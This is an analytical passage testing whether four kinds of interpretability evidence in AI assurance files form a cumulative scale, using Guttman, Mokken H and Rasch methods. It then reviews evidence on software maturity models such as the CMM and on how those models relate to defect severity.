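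Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, traces the 0.60 threshold to Herbert Menzel, who suggested in 1953 that the acceptable level might lie between 0.60 and 0.65. Menzel divided the errors by the largest number possible, which he calculated from the items and from the respondents, using the smaller result. Here the items give 24 and the files give 26, so his coefficient is 1 − 6/24 = 0.75 or 1 − 12/24 = 0.50, the same as above. Linacre also quotes a later writer who calls 0.60 an "arbitrary convention" but applies it to a different coefficient, which divides the errors by the number expected from chance. The two coefficients gave very different values for the same data in Linacre's simulations, so a report that a "scalability coefficient" exceeded 0.60 means little without the formula.

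Neither MMR nor Menzel's maximum gives the result that unrelated items would produce. Goodman (1959), in *Simple Statistical Methods for Scalogram Analysis*, developed tests of whether reproducibility differs significantly from that result, and one of the two chance measures that Kenny and Rubin suggested also assumes unrelated items. If each column of answers were shuffled among the 20 files, the column totals would stay the same but any connection between items would disappear. A file would then have the pattern 1010 with probability 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.171. Multiplying the probability of each irregular pattern by its number of errors, and adding these up across the 20 files, gives an average total of 7.2 errors by fewest changes and 14.4 by total score.

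Unrelated items would therefore pass both tests, with an average reproducibility of 0.909 (counting errors by fewest changes) and a scalability of about 0.70. The reproducibility of 0.925 that looked like support for a scale corresponds to six errors, and chance alone would produce about seven.

### Loevinger's and Mokken's H

The psychologist Jane Loevinger introduced a coefficient in the 1940s that uses chance as its baseline, and the political scientist Robert Mokken adapted it in 1971. It counts Guttman errors in each pair of items, where the easier item is the one that more cases pass. For items i and j, with i the easier:

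Hᵢⱼ = 1 − Fᵢⱼ/Eᵢⱼ, where Eᵢⱼ = n(1 − pᵢ)pⱼ

Fᵢⱼ is the observed number of errors, Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the items were unrelated, and n is the number of cases. H is 1 if there are no errors, 0 if there are as many as chance would produce, and negative if there are more. *An Instructional Module on Mokken Scale Analysis* (Wind, 2017) has an example in which 268 students answered two exam questions. Sixteen students got only the harder one right, and the number expected by chance was 34.57, so H = 1 − 16/34.57 = 0.54.

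For a whole set of items, H is one minus the sum of observed errors over the sum of expected errors. The 20 files give:

| Pair, easier item first | Observed errors | Expected errors | H for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging, attribution | 1 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Logging, features | 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Logging, circuits | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Attribution, features | 4 | 4.50 | 0.11 |
| Attribution, circuits | 2 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
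| Features, circuits | 1 | 2.20 | 0.55 |
| **All pairs** | **8** | **9.85** | **0.19** |

Van der Ark, Croon and Sijtsma (2008), in *Mokken Scale Analysis for Dichotomous Items Using Marginal Models*, give Mokken's rules of thumb for H. A set of items with H below 0.30 is unscalable for practical purposes, and a scale is weak from 0.30, moderate from 0.40 and strong from 0.50. The four items have an H of 0.19, so they don't form a scale by these rules.

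A Mokken scale must also meet two conditions whose failure may not be apparent from the total. Every pair must have a positive H, and every item's H, calculated from its combined errors with all the other items, must reach a chosen minimum, usually 0.30. The pair of logging and attribution fails the first condition because of a single file, 0100. The item H values are 0.13 for logging, 0.00 for attribution, 0.30 for features and 0.32 for circuits. Attribution produces seven errors with the other items, the same number expected by chance, so it has no place in the order in these files.

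The 0.30 threshold is a convention too. Roskam and colleagues call it "in a sense arbitrary" and compare it to the choice of a significance level. They note that Mokken and a co-author later raised the possibility of lower limits, such as 0.15, without a clear criterion for a satisfactory value. Wind warns that the rules of thumb come mostly from psychological measurement and may mean something different for educational tests. Nobody has worked out what value an assurance scale would need.

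The table compares the coefficients for the 20 files. Its last column gives the average result for unrelated items with the same totals.

| Coefficient | Value | Customary threshold | Verdict | Unrelated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility, fewest changes | 0.925 | 0.90 | Pass | 0.91 |
| Reproducibility, total score | 0.85 | 0.90 | Fail | 0.82 |
| Scalability, fewest changes | 0.75 | 0.60 | Pass | 0.70 |
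| Scalability, total score | 0.50 | 0.60 | Fail | 0.40 |
| H | 0.19 | 0.30 | Fail | 0 |

The verdicts conflict even though the evidence behind them is similar. The three error counts are 6 against an expected 7.2, 12 against 14.4, and 8 against 9.85, so each is between 16% and 19% below chance. The passes come from fixed thresholds that unrelated items can reach. H shows how weak the evidence is because it compares errors with the number expected by chance, so it is the better choice for testing the claimed order.

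### The Rasch model

Guttman's ideal has no room for luck. A case either has enough of the underlying attribute to pass an item or it doesn't. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, replaces this step with a gradual rise in the chance of passing:

P(case i passes item j) = e^(θᵢ − bⱼ) / (1 + e^(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the level of the case and bⱼ is the difficulty of the item, and the chance of passing depends only on the difference between them. A case whose level equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. The chance is 73% if its level is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. If a case's level lies halfway between two items that are one unit apart, it has a 38% chance of failing the easier item and a 38% chance of passing the harder one. It does both, which is a Guttman error, about 14% of the time. Such errors are normal under the Rasch model,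 so the test is whether they occur as often as the model predicts.

Linacre argues that ordering cases by total score leads directly to this model. If the model holds, the total contains all the information in the answers about a case's level, so files with the patterns 1100 and 1010 get the same estimate. An auditor who ranks files by their highest kind of evidence would put the second above the first, which the model does not support.

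We can test the model without estimating any levels. Under the model, among files that pass exactly one of two items, the odds that it is the easier one depend only on the difference in difficulty. In the example, five files have attribution without features and four have features without attribution, so the odds are 5 to 4. For features and circuits the odds are 6 to 1. The model implies that the odds multiply, so for attribution and circuits they should be about 5/4 × 6, or 7.5 to 1. The observed odds are 8 to 2, or 4 to 1. Only two files have circuits without attribution, so the gap is no real evidence against the model.

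Data can therefore be compatible with the Rasch model and still have a low H. Mokken's approach makes fewer assumptions than Rasch's. *Mokken Scale Analysis* (van Schuur, 2003) places it between the Guttman scale and models with a fixed formula, such as Rasch's. Mokken's basic model requires a single underlying attribute, a chance of passing each item that never falls as the attribute rises, and items that are unrelated among cases at the same level of the attribute.

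Roskam and colleagues object that H doesn't measure whether these requirements hold. It counts every departure from Guttman's ideal as an error, even random ones that the model allows. It also depends on who is in the sample. If all 20 files came from developers at the same level, H would be near zero even if the items fit the Rasch model perfectly, because there would be no differences to detect. A sample of very different developers could give the same items a high H. Linacre similarly found that in simulated Rasch data, reproducibility of 0.90 implied a widely spread sample, and he concludes that the Guttman coefficients have "little to offer" in judging data quality.

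The objection is a sound criticism of H as a test of the model. It matters less for an auditor, who wants to know whether one kind of evidence predicts the others in the files developers submit. H is a reasonable measure of that. The objection still means that a low H in one group of developers can't rule out a scale in a more varied group, and that analysts shouldn't compare values of H from different populations as if they depended only on the items.

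### How little 20 files can show

*Standard Errors of Scalability Coefficients in Two-Level Mokken Scale Analysis* describes how researchers have derived standard errors for H.

*Standard Errors of Scalability Coefficients in Two-Level Mokken Scale Analysis* credits Kuijpers and colleagues (2013) with a method for estimating how much H would vary across new samples generated by the same mix of patterns. For the 20 files, the standard error is about 0.21, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −0.21 (worse than chance) to 0.59 (a strong scale). The interval is approximate because the method assumes a large sample.

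Changing a single answer could also change the result. If a second reviewer judged the circuit in the 1001 file unusable, the file would become 1000. The observed errors would fall to 6 and the expected errors to 8.75, raising H to 0.31, just above the threshold. The items would still fail Mokken's other two conditions, but anyone who looked only at H would conclude that they form a weak scale.

Dropping an item has a larger effect. Without attribution, the other three items produce one error where chance predicts 2.85, so H = 0.65 and the set counts as a strong scale that meets every condition. The standard software can select items in this way automatically. An analyst who removed attribution and reported only the other three items would have a result that depends on a single file, and would no longer be testing the claimed order. The analyst should therefore fix the items and their expected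 order before seeing the data. H takes its order from the sample, where attribution counts as easier than features only because one more file has it.

Precision improves slowly as files are added. With the same mix of patterns, it would take about 340 files to narrow the interval to 0.10 on either side. Van der Ark and colleagues use data from 484 children who took a test of balance problems, and the standard errors of H for its five subscales still range from 0.027 to 0.068.

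### Do the items keep their order?

H indicates how precisely the total score ranks cases. The claimed order also requires the items to have the same order of difficulty for cases at every level, a property called invariant item ordering. A high H doesn't establish this property, even in a large sample.

Sijtsma, Meijer and van der Ark (2011), in *Mokken scale analysis as time goes by*, show the difference with two pairs of items that both have an H of 0.40. In one pair, the same item is easier at every level, while in the other the items' order reverses partway up the scale. They also warn against inferring an order for individuals from an order in the whole group, which would be like assuming that a man is 182 cm tall because his group averages 182 cm.

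In the children's data for one of the balance subscales, the five items have an H of 0.70, which is very strong. But between 68% and 73% of the children passed each item, and two items had the same pass rate to three decimal places. The total score separates stronger children from weaker ones very well, but the items have hardly any order.

A high H for the four kinds of evidence could arise in the same way. Well-funded developers might produce all four and others almost none, so the kinds would be correlated without forming steps. Or attribution might be easier than features for outside researchers but harder for companies that have already trained SAEs on their own models. The pooled data would then show a single order even though each group had its own.

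Wind describes a check for this. The analyst groups cases by their score on the remaining items and compares the two items of interest within each group. For attribution and features, the remaining items are logging and circuits:

| Score on logging and circuits | Files | With attribution | With features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Attribution evidence is more common than feature evidence in the first two groups but less common in the third, which contains the files with the most other evidence. This reversal involves four files and could easily be chance. Wind gives a default minimum of 50 cases per group for a related check, which tests whether the pass rate rises with the score.

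Researchers often skip the check for invariant item ordering. In *A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis*, Sijtsma and van der Ark (2017) found that 97% of the recent applications they selected reported scalability coefficients, but only 22% reported on invariant item ordering. Checking the order can reveal problems that scalability coefficients don't show. In their example, 541 heart patients completed a personality questionnaire with two seven-item parts, which had H values of 0.55 and 0.52. Under the most rigorous check of item order, only four of the 14 items showed no sign of a violation.

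### Easy items, imposed orders and failures

Items that nearly every case passes can inflate reproducibility. Suppose a regulator adds two questions to the 20 files, whether the file names the model and whether it is dated, and every file passes both. There are now 120 answers instead of 80, with no new errors. Reproducibility by total score rises from 0.85 to 1 − 12/120 = 0.90, so the set now passes as a scale, although the relations among the four kinds of evidence are unchanged. H stays at 0.19 because an item that every file passes adds no observed or expected errors.

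In one subscale of the balance test, between 92% and 97% of the children passed each of the five items. Predicting that every child passes every item would be right 95% of the time, so reproducibility by fewest changes can't be lower than 0.95. Yet van der Ark and colleagues found an H of only 0.205 and classed the items as unscalable. Operational logging could similarly raise reproducibility in assurance files without making the items scalable, since the EU's logging duty would make it nearly universal among high-risk systems.

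Submission rules can also produce a cumulative pattern. If an authority accepted features only from developers that had submitted attribution, and circuits only from those that had submitted both, no file could have the pattern 1010. If the six irregular developers in the example then supplied the lower items they lacked, the files would be 1000 five times, 1100 five times, 1110 six times and 1111 four times, with no errors and an H of 1. The perfect fit would come from the rule, and a heat map produced only to satisfy it would count as much as a careful one. A coding rule can have the same effect, for instance if reviewers automatically record features as present whenever a file includes circuits. A good fit is therefore evidence of a cumulative scale only if the rules allowed irregular patterns to occur.

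Even a fit that passes all these checks shows only which kinds of evidence occur together. The underlying attribute might be the quality of a developer's safety work, but it might equally be the size of its budget. Researchers have applied the Rasch model to software practices as well as exam questions, and in both cases the model describes only the answers, not later results. In the 20 files, both systems with the full set of evidence could fail badly in their first month of use or run for years without trouble, and every coefficient would be the same. Testing the claim about failures also requires records of failures.

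## Do software maturity levels form a cumulative scale?

Since the 1980s, software engineers have sorted good practices into stages, treated each stage as the basis for the next, and rated organisations by the stage they have reached. The claimed order of interpretability evidence has the same form. The difference is that software assessors have rated hundreds of organisations, and researchers have used some of those ratings to check whether the stages form a cumulative scale.

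### Nolan's stage hypothesis

*An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999) traces the idea to a stage model that Nolan published in 1973. Nolan found that computing budgets at three firms rose along an S-shaped curve, and he used the bends in the curve to define four stages: initiation, contagion, control and integration. In the integration stage, for example, planning is well established and managers use cost-benefit analysis to justify new systems. Nolan and his colleagues later turned this description into advice for managers, other work extended it to six stages, and textbooks taught it as a well-grounded theory.

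Researchers later tested Nolan's stage hypothesis. El Emam and Goldenson quote a review of those tests, which concluded that most of the testable hypotheses had not been confirmed and that the criteria of maturity "do not reliably move together, or even always in the same direction". This is a serious problem for any stage theory, because no single stage describes a firm that plans well but can't control its costs, or one that does the reverse. Some researchers still valued the hypothesis as a way to organise their work, and others argued that Nolan's observations were basically accurate and the model only needed refining.

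### The Capability Maturity Model

The best-known software model came from a procurement problem. The US federal government wanted a way to judge the capability of its software contractors, and in November 1986 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that the Department of Defense funds at Carnegie Mellon University, began work on one. Its designer, Watts Humphrey, built on work at IBM, where colleagues had adapted a five-stage grid from a book on quality management. The institute released a questionnaire in 1987 and later expanded the framework into the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, describe five maturity levels:

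| Level | Name | What the organisation does | Key process areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Improvises, and depends on individual effort | 0 |
| 2 | Repeatable | Tracks cost, schedule and functionality on each project | 6 |
| 3 | Defined | Uses a documented standard process on all projects | 7 |
| 4 | Managed | Measures and controls its process and product quality | 2 |
| 5 | Optimizing | Uses the measurements to keep improving the process | 3 |

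A key process area is a group of related practices with its own goals, such as project planning at level 2 or peer reviews at level 3.

According to Paulk and colleagues, the improvements at each stage are the foundation for those at the next. They say managers should get planning and tracking under control before they tackle technical and organisational matters, because even strong engineering can't make up for unsound management. This is a claim about what works. Two programmers can still review each other's code on a project with no written schedule, so the claim predicts a cumulative pattern only if practices without their foundation tend not to last. Paulk and colleagues call levels 4 and 5, the top of the scale, "relatively unknown territory" and say that they defined them from a few software examples and by analogy with other industries.

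They also correctly describe the five levels as an ordinal scale, but that doesn't make the scale cumulative. An organisation reaches a level only if it satisfies every applicable area at that level and below. One that satisfies all the level 3 areas but fails a single level 2 area is rated 1, the same as an organisation that satisfies none of them. This rule hides every Guttman error, so a table of maturity levels can't show whether the practices are cumulative. Testing that requires the answers about individual practices.

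Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues (1996) note in *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods* that the US Navy and Air Force were already using assessment scores to award contracts, although there had been little empirical study of the core premises behind most assessment methods.

### A scale in a different order

Dekleva and Drehmer (1997) tested the order in *Measuring Software Engineering Evolution*, using answers about the CMM's key practices from an extended study of software maintenance. The answers fit the Rasch model, so the practices seemed to lie along a single scale of difficulty, from those most organisations have to those few have.

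The line did not follow the official levels. El Emam and Goldenson report the order from the pair's first analysis, four years earlier, which used the questions in the 1987 framework. The reasoning was that an organisation should answer yes to the questions from levels it has passed and no to those from levels it hasn't reached. The results did not support the official path, and the two researchers called its ordering "arbitrary". They proposed another, whose first five stages contain 22 questions:

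| Stage in the data | Subject | Official level 2 | Official level 3 | Official level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews and change control | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Standard process and project management | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Review management and configuration control | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Software process improvement | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Review and test coverage | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last three columns show the number of questions from each official level. The first stage includes code reviews and design reviews, which are both level 3, along with two level 2 questions about controlling changes to code and requirements. Formal procedures for estimating cost and drawing up schedules, which are level 2, come in the second stage, and a formal procedure for estimating the size of the software, also level 2, comes only in the third. This is probably because a team can start reviewing code right away,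 whereas a formal estimating procedure requires records of past projects and takes time to write.

The official order in Humphrey's framework put the hard practices near the top but largely failed to separate levels 2 and 3. If you pair each level 4 question with each question from levels 2 and 3, the level 4 question comes at a later stage in 78 pairs and an earlier stage in only 8. If you pair the level 2 questions with the level 3 questions in the same way, the level 2 question comes earlier in 24 pairs, later in 16, and at the same stage in the other 16.

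A set of items can therefore form a scale even when their official order is wrong. For example, an organisation might control changes and review its code and designs but have no formal cost estimates. In the order from the data, this is an ordinary organisation at the first stage. Under the official framework, it looks anomalous because it has two level 3 practices but lacks a level 2 one, and an assessor would tell it to work on its estimates. For the four kinds of interpretability evidence, a good fit to the Rasch model would not settle whether attribution comes before or after features.

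The order from the data also has limits. The Rasch model orders practices by how readily organisations report them, so an "earlier" practice is a more common one, not necessarily one that each organisation adopted first. El Emam and Goldenson object, more seriously, that the order does not come only from successful organisations. Perhaps the failing ones did code reviews first and failed because they neglected their estimates. The official order could then still be the better advice, even though fewer organisations follow it, and only data on results such as defects could show whether it is.

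El Emam and Goldenson conclude that the official path is best treated as a suggestion. They cite a company using the CMM to improve its process, which reported that business demands often forced it to make improvements "in an order which is counter to the CMM". However, in a survey of people whose organisations had been through a CMM assessment, over 80% said that the model gave valuable direction about the order in which to improve. That is a good reason to publish a list of priorities, but it is not evidence that the list matches how organisations develop, since a team that can work on only a few things at once may welcome any sensible list.

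### When everyone knows the expected order

One study points the other way. It concerns ISO/IEC 15504, an international standard for process assessment that organisations tried out in the SPICE trials while it was being developed. Assessors using the standard give each process, such as design, its own capability level from 0 to 5, whereas the CMM arranges the processes themselves in levels. A process's capability level depends on whether the organisation carries it out, manages it, follows a standard version of it, controls it with measurements, and keeps improving it.

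El Emam and Goldenson mention the study only in a footnote, because it was unpublished. The study strongly indicated that organisations achieve these capabilities in the order the standard lays down. El Emam and Goldenson had expected this result and give it little weight. The organisations had joined trials of the standard, so they were already inclined to follow its order, and the assessors knew the order too. A better test would use organisations that have never heard of the standard.

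Another reason to discount the result is that some of the order is built into the definitions. At level 4, for instance, an organisation performs "the defined process" within measured limits, and it must establish that process at level 3. An assessor who takes this wording literally can hardly award level 4 for a process that fails level 3, so a good fit may show only that assessors applied the definitions.

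The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Dekleva and Drehmer ordered different practices, such as code reviews and cost estimates, whereas the trials ordered degrees of control over the same process. The claimed order of interpretability evidence is closer to Dekleva and Drehmer's, since it ranks different kinds of evidence, such as heat maps and circuits.

### One dimension or several?

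A cumulative scale should measure one thing, and several researchers have tested whether process maturity scales do. They mostly used factor analysis or the related principal component analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among items.

El Emam and Goldenson conclude from early results that process capability is clearly not one-dimensional. They describe a study of individuals in three organisations whose answers about CMM goals split into dimensions such as planning, quality assurance, configuration management and training. They also reanalysed data from 50 organisations, covering 13 process areas from levels 2 and 3, and found three dimensions that mixed the two levels, as in the Rasch results. Peer reviews, a level 3 area, grouped with project planning and tracking from level 2. Requirements management, from level 2, grouped with two level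 3 areas. Another study found two dimensions in the ISO/IEC 15504 capability levels, one for levels 1 to 3 and one for levels 4 and 5.

The largest study, Jung and Goldenson's *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model* (2002), had much tidier results. It used 676 CMM assessments from January 2000 to April 2002, which rated each process area as either satisfied or not. Among the 78 organisations assessed on all levels, Jung and Goldenson found three dimensions. One matched the level 2 process areas, one matched those of level 3, and the third combined levels 4 and 5. They take this as support for the CMM's structure, but say that the distinction between levels 4 and 5 needs more study.

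Finding three dimensions is weak evidence against a single scale, because a perfect cumulative scale would have produced almost the same result. Yes/no items with very different pass rates can't correlate strongly, even without a single Guttman error. Of the 78 organisations, 77 had reached at least level 2, 70 at least level 3, 60 at least level 4, and 52 level 5. If each had satisfied every area up to its own level and none above, the correlation between a level 2 area and a level 3 area would be only 0.34.

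Factor analysis gives each dimension an eigenvalue, which measures how many items' worth of variation the dimension accounts for, and analysts commonly keep the dimensions with eigenvalues above 1. The perfect scale in this imaginary case has eigenvalues of 10.1, 4.1, 2.3 and 0.5, so an analyst would keep three dimensions. The three dimensions Jung and Goldenson found had eigenvalues of 9.9, 4.1 and 2.3. The merging of levels 4 and 5 also has an ordinary explanation, since nearly as many organisations had reached level 5 as level 4. The three dimensions are therefore no evidence against a single cumulative scale.

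They aren't strong evidence for a cumulative scale either, because few of these organisations could have satisfied a higher-level area while lacking a lower-level one. The 60 at levels 4 and 5 couldn't have, because they had satisfied everything through level 4. The larger groups have the same weakness. Jung and Goldenson had ratings on both level 2 and level 3 areas for 408 organisations, but only 26 of these were at level 1, so at most 26 could have satisfied a level 3 area while failing a level 2 one. The study doesn't report how many did. It suggests further research on goals that organisations satisfy out of order.

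The sample is also biased towards the official order. Organisations volunteered for these assessments or had sponsors who required them, and many were using the CMM to decide what to improve next. An organisation that works through the levels in the CMM's order before its assessment will appear to fit a cumulative scale, whatever that order is. This objection applies less to Dekleva and Drehmer's result, because it doesn't reproduce the CMM's order.

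### Consistent answers and agreeing assessors

Reliability is the best-documented property of these assessments. Researchers have measured it in two ways, and neither tests the order.

Internal consistency is the extent to which the items rise and fall together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is 0 if the items share nothing and 1 if they agree perfectly. For N items with variances σᵢ² and a total score with variance σ²:

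α = N/(N − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σ²)

A common minimum for alpha is 0.9 when important decisions depend on the score. The CMM's 1987 questionnaire reached about 0.94, and Jung and Goldenson found values above 0.9 for each of their three dimensions. The formula for alpha does not use the order of the items. If the institute had swapped the labels on levels 2 and 3, every item would have kept its variance, and the alpha for the whole questionnaire would have been the same.

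A high alpha can also depend on a single organisation. Jung and Goldenson report an alpha of 1 for the level 2 areas among the 156 organisations assessed through level 4 or higher. All but one of the 156 had reached level 2 and so had satisfied all five areas in the analysis. The remaining organisation must have failed all five, because passing one of them would have lowered alpha.

Reliability also depends on the number of items. El Emam and Goldenson give the questionnaire's reliability as 0.94 with 85 items, and show that it falls to 0.84 with 26 items of the same quality. With four such items, as many as the claimed order has, it would be roughly 0.4. An assurance scale with one yes/no question per kind of evidence would be reliable enough for important decisions only if its questions were far more closely related to each other than the CMM's are.

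The other approach is to ask whether assessors agree. In the SPICE trials, assessment teams split into groups that attended the same interviews, read the same documents, and then rated each process separately as not, partially, largely or fully achieving each attribute. Researchers compared the ratings with Cohen's kappa, the observed agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

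κ = (P_O − P_E)/(1 − P_E)

Here P_O is the share of ratings on which the groups agree and P_E is the share expected by chance. In El Emam and Goldenson's invented example, two groups agree on 38% of ratings when chance would give 27%, so kappa is 0.15. Agreement was much higher in the real assessments, where half of the processes had a kappa above 0.62, a quarter had one above 0.78, and the lowest quarter were at 0.44 or below. Values under 0.40 are poor by a standard that medical researchers use for doctors' diagnoses, so El Emam and Goldenson consider most of the ratings respectable.

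That seems fair, although the set-up made agreement easier because both groups had the same evidence. The comparison leaves out any disagreement that would arise if two teams chose their own interviews and documents. The lead assessor's experience probably affects reliability too. When 26 people at a SPICE project meeting rated what affects reliability, 24 rated the lead assessor's experience and competence as a high influence.

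Disagreement between assessors affects tests for a cumulative scale, because an assessor who wrongly fails an organisation on an easy practice can add a Guttman error to the data. Rating mistakes alone could therefore produce a moderate number of errors. But random mistakes make an order less clear without reversing it, so they are unlikely to explain why code reviews moved from level 3 to the first stage.

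### Levels drawn from the data

Later researchers have kept the Rasch model and relied less on the official levels. Rönkkö, Järvi and Mäkelä (2008), in *Measuring and Comparing the Adoption of Software Process Practices*, surveyed 86 small and medium-sized software firms. They built one Rasch scale for process maturity and another for agile methods, which are lighter, more flexible ways to develop software, and found the two complementary in these firms. The study adds a second sample in which researchers could validate a maturity scale, this time outside large government contractors. But its main finding is about how maturity relates to agile methods, so it doesn't show which order of practices is correct.

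In *Using Quantitative Analyses to Construct a Capability Maturity Model for Business Intelligence*, Raber, Winter and Wortmann (2012) derived maturity levels from data, rather than defining the levels first and testing them afterwards, as is usual and as happened with Humphrey's framework. They had data on 58 capabilities in business intelligence, the use of company data to support decisions. They used the Rasch model to place the capabilities by difficulty, then divided them into five levels with cluster analysis, which groups similar items. With this method, a practice can't end up at the wrong level merely because an expert expected it there. The same method could be applied to interpretability evidence if enough developers answered questions about what they had produced, without being told beforehand which answers should come first.

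## Do higher software levels go with fewer failures?

A maturity scale with its steps in the wrong order can still predict failures. If organisations at higher levels have more good practices and so ship fewer serious bugs, the levels have predictive validity, even if the official order puts code reviews too late. Predictive validity is what matters most to buyers. A military customer that awards contracts by maturity level wants software that works and has little interest in whether the practices form a cumulative scale.

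Researchers have compared software levels with defects since the 1990s, and most have found fewer or less severe defects at higher levels. But the evidence comes from a few firms, and the most detailed study does not measure the number of failures.

### One system over twenty years

Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2012), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, followed one division of a large information technology company for about 20 years. The division was building an inventory management system for a single customer, and the system grew to 7.7 million lines of code. In the first twelve years the division rose from CMM level 1 to level 3. It slipped to level 2 in year 13, recovered a year later, and reached level 5 by the final years of the study.

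The records cover 7,545 defects. Testers found 6,190 of them before the customer accepted the software (development defects), and users found the other 1,355 afterwards (production defects). The study counts the top two of its four defect grades, crashes and functional failures, as severe. 58% of the development defects and 61% of the production defects were severe. The data are unusually trustworthy for this field because outside assessors set the maturity levels, the developer and the customer checked each other's defect reports, and the two agreed on how complex each project was before work began.

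The study estimates the probability that a defect is severe, given that someone has found it:

P(severe) = Φ(b₀ + b₁·level + b₂·size + b₃·complexity + b₄·ambiguity + interactions)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Size is the number of lines of code, and ambiguity is how unclear the customer's requirements were. The interactions let the effect of the level vary with the other three variables. For production defects, the model also includes the share of the same product's development defects that were severe. A negative b₁ means severe defects make up a smaller share of all defects at higher levels.

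The estimate of b₁ is −0.069 for development defects and −0.370 for production defects. For an average project, moving up one level lowers the chance that a development defect is severe from about 61% to 58%. For a production defect, the chance falls from about 64% to 49%.

The production result is robust within these data. Without the interactions the coefficient is still −0.299, and the raw correlation between level and severity is also negative (−0.15). The development result is fragile. Its p-value is 0.03 in a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect in only one direction. Without the interactions the coefficient is −0.046, with a p-value of 0.10, and the raw correlation is close to zero (−0.009). The sample is also smaller than the number of defects suggests, because all the defects in one product share a team, a design and a maturity level, and an average of 50 severe development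 defects per product implies only about 70 products.

The effect depended heavily on the project's complexity. In projects half a standard deviation above average complexity, the share of development defects that were severe fell from 65.8% at level 1 to 45.4% at level 5. In projects half a standard deviation below average, it barely changed.

| Severe share of defects | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
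| Development, complex projects | 65.8% | 45.4% |
| Development, simple projects | 61.3% | 60.2% |
| Production, complex projects | 83.0% | 17.4% |
| Production, simple projects | 76.7% | 36.9% |

Harter and colleagues had expected this because they thought discipline helps control complex work but adds little when the work is easy. Their reasoning is plausible for development, but in production the severe share fell by more than half in simple projects too. Project size and the clarity of the requirements mattered in a similar way. Among development defects, the severe share fell from 69% to 44% in large projects but rose slightly in small ones, from 58% to 61%. It fell from 64% to 47% where the requirements were clear, but only from 63% to 59% where they were vague.

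These percentages are the model's predictions, not counts of defects, and those at the ends of the range may be unreliable. At level 5, the model predicts that a smaller share of defects will be severe in complex projects than in simple ones, both in development and in production. A good process seems unlikely to cause that. It is more likely that the model fits one slope for each kind of project and extends it to combinations that were rare. Complexity and maturity rose together (correlation 0.58 among development defects), so the division probably built few complex products at level 1 and few simple ones at level 5. Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects at four level 5 organisations and found that most factors thought to affect effort, quality and schedule mattered less there. That would fit a narrower gap between complex and simple projects better than a reversed one.

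### A smaller severe share can hide more failures or fewer

The outcome in this study is the share of detected defects that are severe, which can rise even when the number of failures falls. Harter and colleagues cite an improvement programme at Hewlett-Packard that, over nine years, cut the density of defects after release by a factor of 6 but cut critical and serious errors by a factor of only 2.5. If both figures refer to the same code, the severe share more than doubled even though customers had fewer serious problems, so this measure would make a successful programme look harmful.

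The opposite can also happen. Suppose a team finds 60 severe and 40 minor defects in one project, then adopts more thorough reviews and finds 60 severe and 90 minor defects in the next. The share of severe defects drops from 60% to 40%, although the team found the same number of them.

The 2012 result therefore needs separate evidence that the total number of defects fell. If both the total and the severe share fell, severe defects must have fallen faster than minor ones. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) provides part of that evidence. It studied 30 software products at one large firm and found that products from higher maturity levels had higher quality. The extra process work took effort, but better quality saved more, so the products took less time and effort overall.

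*The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), an earlier conference paper, appears to describe the same 30 products, which a systems integration division built between 1984 and 1996. It measures quality by the defects that the developer, and then the customer, found before acceptance, so it provides little direct evidence about failures in use.

Harter and Slaughter (2000), in *Process Maturity and Software Quality*, followed 31 to 33 products through to production. The link between maturity and quality was strong in development (p below 0.001), weaker at acceptance (p about 0.02) and weakest in production, where the p-value was 0.06 by one method and 0.04 by another. All of these p-values are one-tailed. The production estimate covers only the direct effect of maturity. Products that were good at one stage tended to stay good at the next,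 so some of the benefit of maturity reaches production through the earlier stages.

All four papers describe the site so similarly that they probably draw on the same division. They are better treated as one long, well-documented case than as four separate confirmations.

### Motorola's halving, and two other firms

*How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) has the best-known figures from another company. It compares 34 projects at Motorola's Government Electronics Division, where about 350 engineers worked on software. Each project rated itself every quarter, scoring its activities in each process area from 1 to 10. A project reached a level only if it averaged at least 7 in every area that the level required.

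| Self-assessed level | Defects per million lines | Productivity (level 2 = 1) | Speed against an older project | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no figure | no figure | 1.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 890 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 9 |
| 3 | 411 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 4 | 205 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 126 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 9 |

The lines are "assembly-equivalent", meaning the division converted its line counts into the amount of low-level code that would do the same work. Diaz and Sligo conclude that each level roughly halves the density of defects. The actual falls are 54%, 50% and 39%, so this is about right, though it overstates the last one.

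Several things weaken the comparison. The projects graded themselves, and most were unfinished. Motorola was also running a company-wide quality programme and a campaign to develop products ten times faster, and Diaz and Sligo acknowledge that the levels don't account for all of the improvement. Motorola also counted a problem as a defect only if it escaped the phase of work in which it arose, so a coding mistake caught by peer review during coding wasn't counted. This is a reasonable way to reward early detection, but it measures how well the division catches its own mistakes, not how often the delivered system fails, which is what a customer would want to know.

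Speed and productivity both got worse between levels 2 and 3. Diaz and Sligo suggest that level 3 requires staff to absorb too many new processes at once, and they call it the least beneficial level to aim for. A stage can therefore be a sensible foundation for later stages even if it is a poor final goal.

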